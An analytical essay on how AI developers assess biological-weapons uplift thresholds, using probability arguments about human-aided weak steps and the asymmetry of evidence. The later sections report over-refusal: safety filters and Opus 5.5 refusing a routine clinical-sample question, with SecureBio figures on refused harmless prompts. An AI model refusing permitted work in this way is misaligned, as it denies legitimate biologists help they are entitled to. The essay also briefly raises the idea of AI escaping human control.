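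Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is more a precaution than a finding. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written about Mythos 5.1 that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it conservatively assumed so. It had done much the same in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out serious uplift, according to *System card*, a summary of its tests of that model.

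For CB-2, Anthropic based its reasoning on the model's weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and hadn't improved on several weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of how far to trust its own technical claims, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model would also assure users that a practical obstacle wasn't a problem, then change its plan as soon as someone objected.

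These are serious faults in an adviser. But an evaluator who concludes from them that a team couldn't succeed is assuming that the project needs the abilities the model lacks and that nobody on the team can supply them.

### A weak step that a person can fix

Suppose a project has five required steps, and a model has a 95 percent chance of getting each of four steps right but only a 10 percent chance on the other. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the project is

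0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.10 ≈ 8 percent

An evaluator who saw this might reasonably call the weak step disqualifying. Now let a person help with that step and raise its chance to 90 percent:

0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.90 ≈ 73 percent

The model is the same in both cases. Improving the steps it already did well would have helped much less, since raising the other four to 99 percent brings the chance of success only to about 10 percent. Repeated attempts could also make up for the weakness, but only if the team can recognise a failure and has the means to try again. If the team does not notice an error in a quantity, it has no reason to retry.

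How reassuring a weakness is depends on who could make up for it, which Anthropic's definition of CB-2 partly takes into account. If only a world-leading specialist could correct the model's judgement, the team would still have to recruit one, so the model wouldn't have replaced the scarce expertise. A weakness that an ordinary biologist could correct offers little reassurance.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence suggests that, with a model's help, biologists can do nearly as well outside their specialty as specialists do. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist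 team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, the specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. The exercise, with five teams and one problem on paper, was too small to be conclusive, and planning a defence against a crop disease may need different expertise from developing a weapon.

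A test of Opus 5.5's judgement gave similarly mixed results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent of the criteria for a good choice, with an interval from 33 to 49. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge, so very little help might be enough to improve their choices. But whoever wrote the hints presumably knew what the model was overlooking, and a team without an expert might not know what hint to give.

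Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 is plausible, since no expert had rated a closely related model as highly as a world-leading specialist. But there is much less evidence that a team couldn't work around the model's weaknesses than that it has them. Weaknesses can also disappear quickly, as the models' bad advice about assembling DNA did within about a year, so each new model needs its own assessment.

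### What a rising floor warns of

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, suggest watching a model's general level of ability, which they call its floor, as well as its peaks. Under their safety frameworks, AI companies look mainly for dangerous peaks, such as skill at hacking or help with weapons. Morris and colleagues argue that a rising floor makes such peaks more likely, because specialised abilities develop more easily on a broad base. They add that a complicated attack requires combining reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge.

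The five-step project shows why a model's weakest step matters. A model that succeeds 95 percent of the time on four steps and 10 percent on the other averages 78 percent per step, but completes the project 8 percent of the time. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time on every step has a lower average, but completes the project 17 percent of the time. An evaluator who looked only at each model's strongest steps would worry about the wrong one. If a person can make up for the weak step, however, the uneven model becomes far more dangerous than the even one. Morris and colleagues recognise that people can bridge a model's gaps. They suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control because it depends on people, but this dependence offers little protection when those people intend harm.

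Morris and colleagues offer this as an argument and call for research to test it. Correlations among benchmark scores give it some support. But a weapons project needs only certain abilities, so the floor that matters is the lowest of those. A model that can't read a clock could still be dangerously good at chemistry. A low overall floor is therefore a poor reason to skip tests for dangerous abilities, though a rising one is a reason to run them sooner and more often.

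### Why ruling out takes more evidence

One convincing case of dangerous help is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, evaluators have to cover every route to the harm, including those where a colleague fixes a step the model handles poorly.

The laboratory trial's negative result is weaker evidence than a positive result would have been. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds of success and that it has no effect. The trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling, and a test of this kind usually has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A positive result would have raised the evaluator's belief in a doubling from 50 percent to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.05), or 88 percent. The negative result lowers it only to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or 40 percent, so the trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices.

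The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do a thousand times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one, and that the safeguards work. The restrictions are then worthwhile unless the chance that the model is dangerous is below about one in a thousand. Starting from even odds, it would take 18 independent trials like this one, all negative, to bring the chance that low. When the possible harms are this unequal, a company can reasonably apply safeguards on evidence that would be too weak to publish in a scientific journal.

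Anthropic's recent practice fits this reasoning. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version of its policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though it judged the model fell short of CB-2. If that judgement is wrong, the public version still has some protection. The judgement matters more for Mythos 5.1, because vetted life scientists can use it with fewer restrictions.

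### What precaution costs

Safeguards also have drawbacks, mostly for legitimate biologists. Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless ones. If one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will stop about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

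In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

Some of the complaints returned with Opus 5.5. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested several models on a colleague's question about a method for preparing clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor Opus 5 and four open models all answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, gave the best answers from two of the open models 85 percent and Opus 5's answer 75 percent. A single question is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows a limit of these safeguards. When a freely available model answers just as well, a refusal inconveniences the researcher and gives the public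 little protection. The case for refusing is stronger where the restricted model is much more capable than the open ones, but a routine question can't show where that is.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures the problem more systematically, using 542 prompts that biologists wrote and sorted by risk. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 percent to 57 percent. Some of the remaining refusals may have been defensible, because SecureBio includes borderline questions in the harmless group, but many would have gone to people asking ordinary biology questions.
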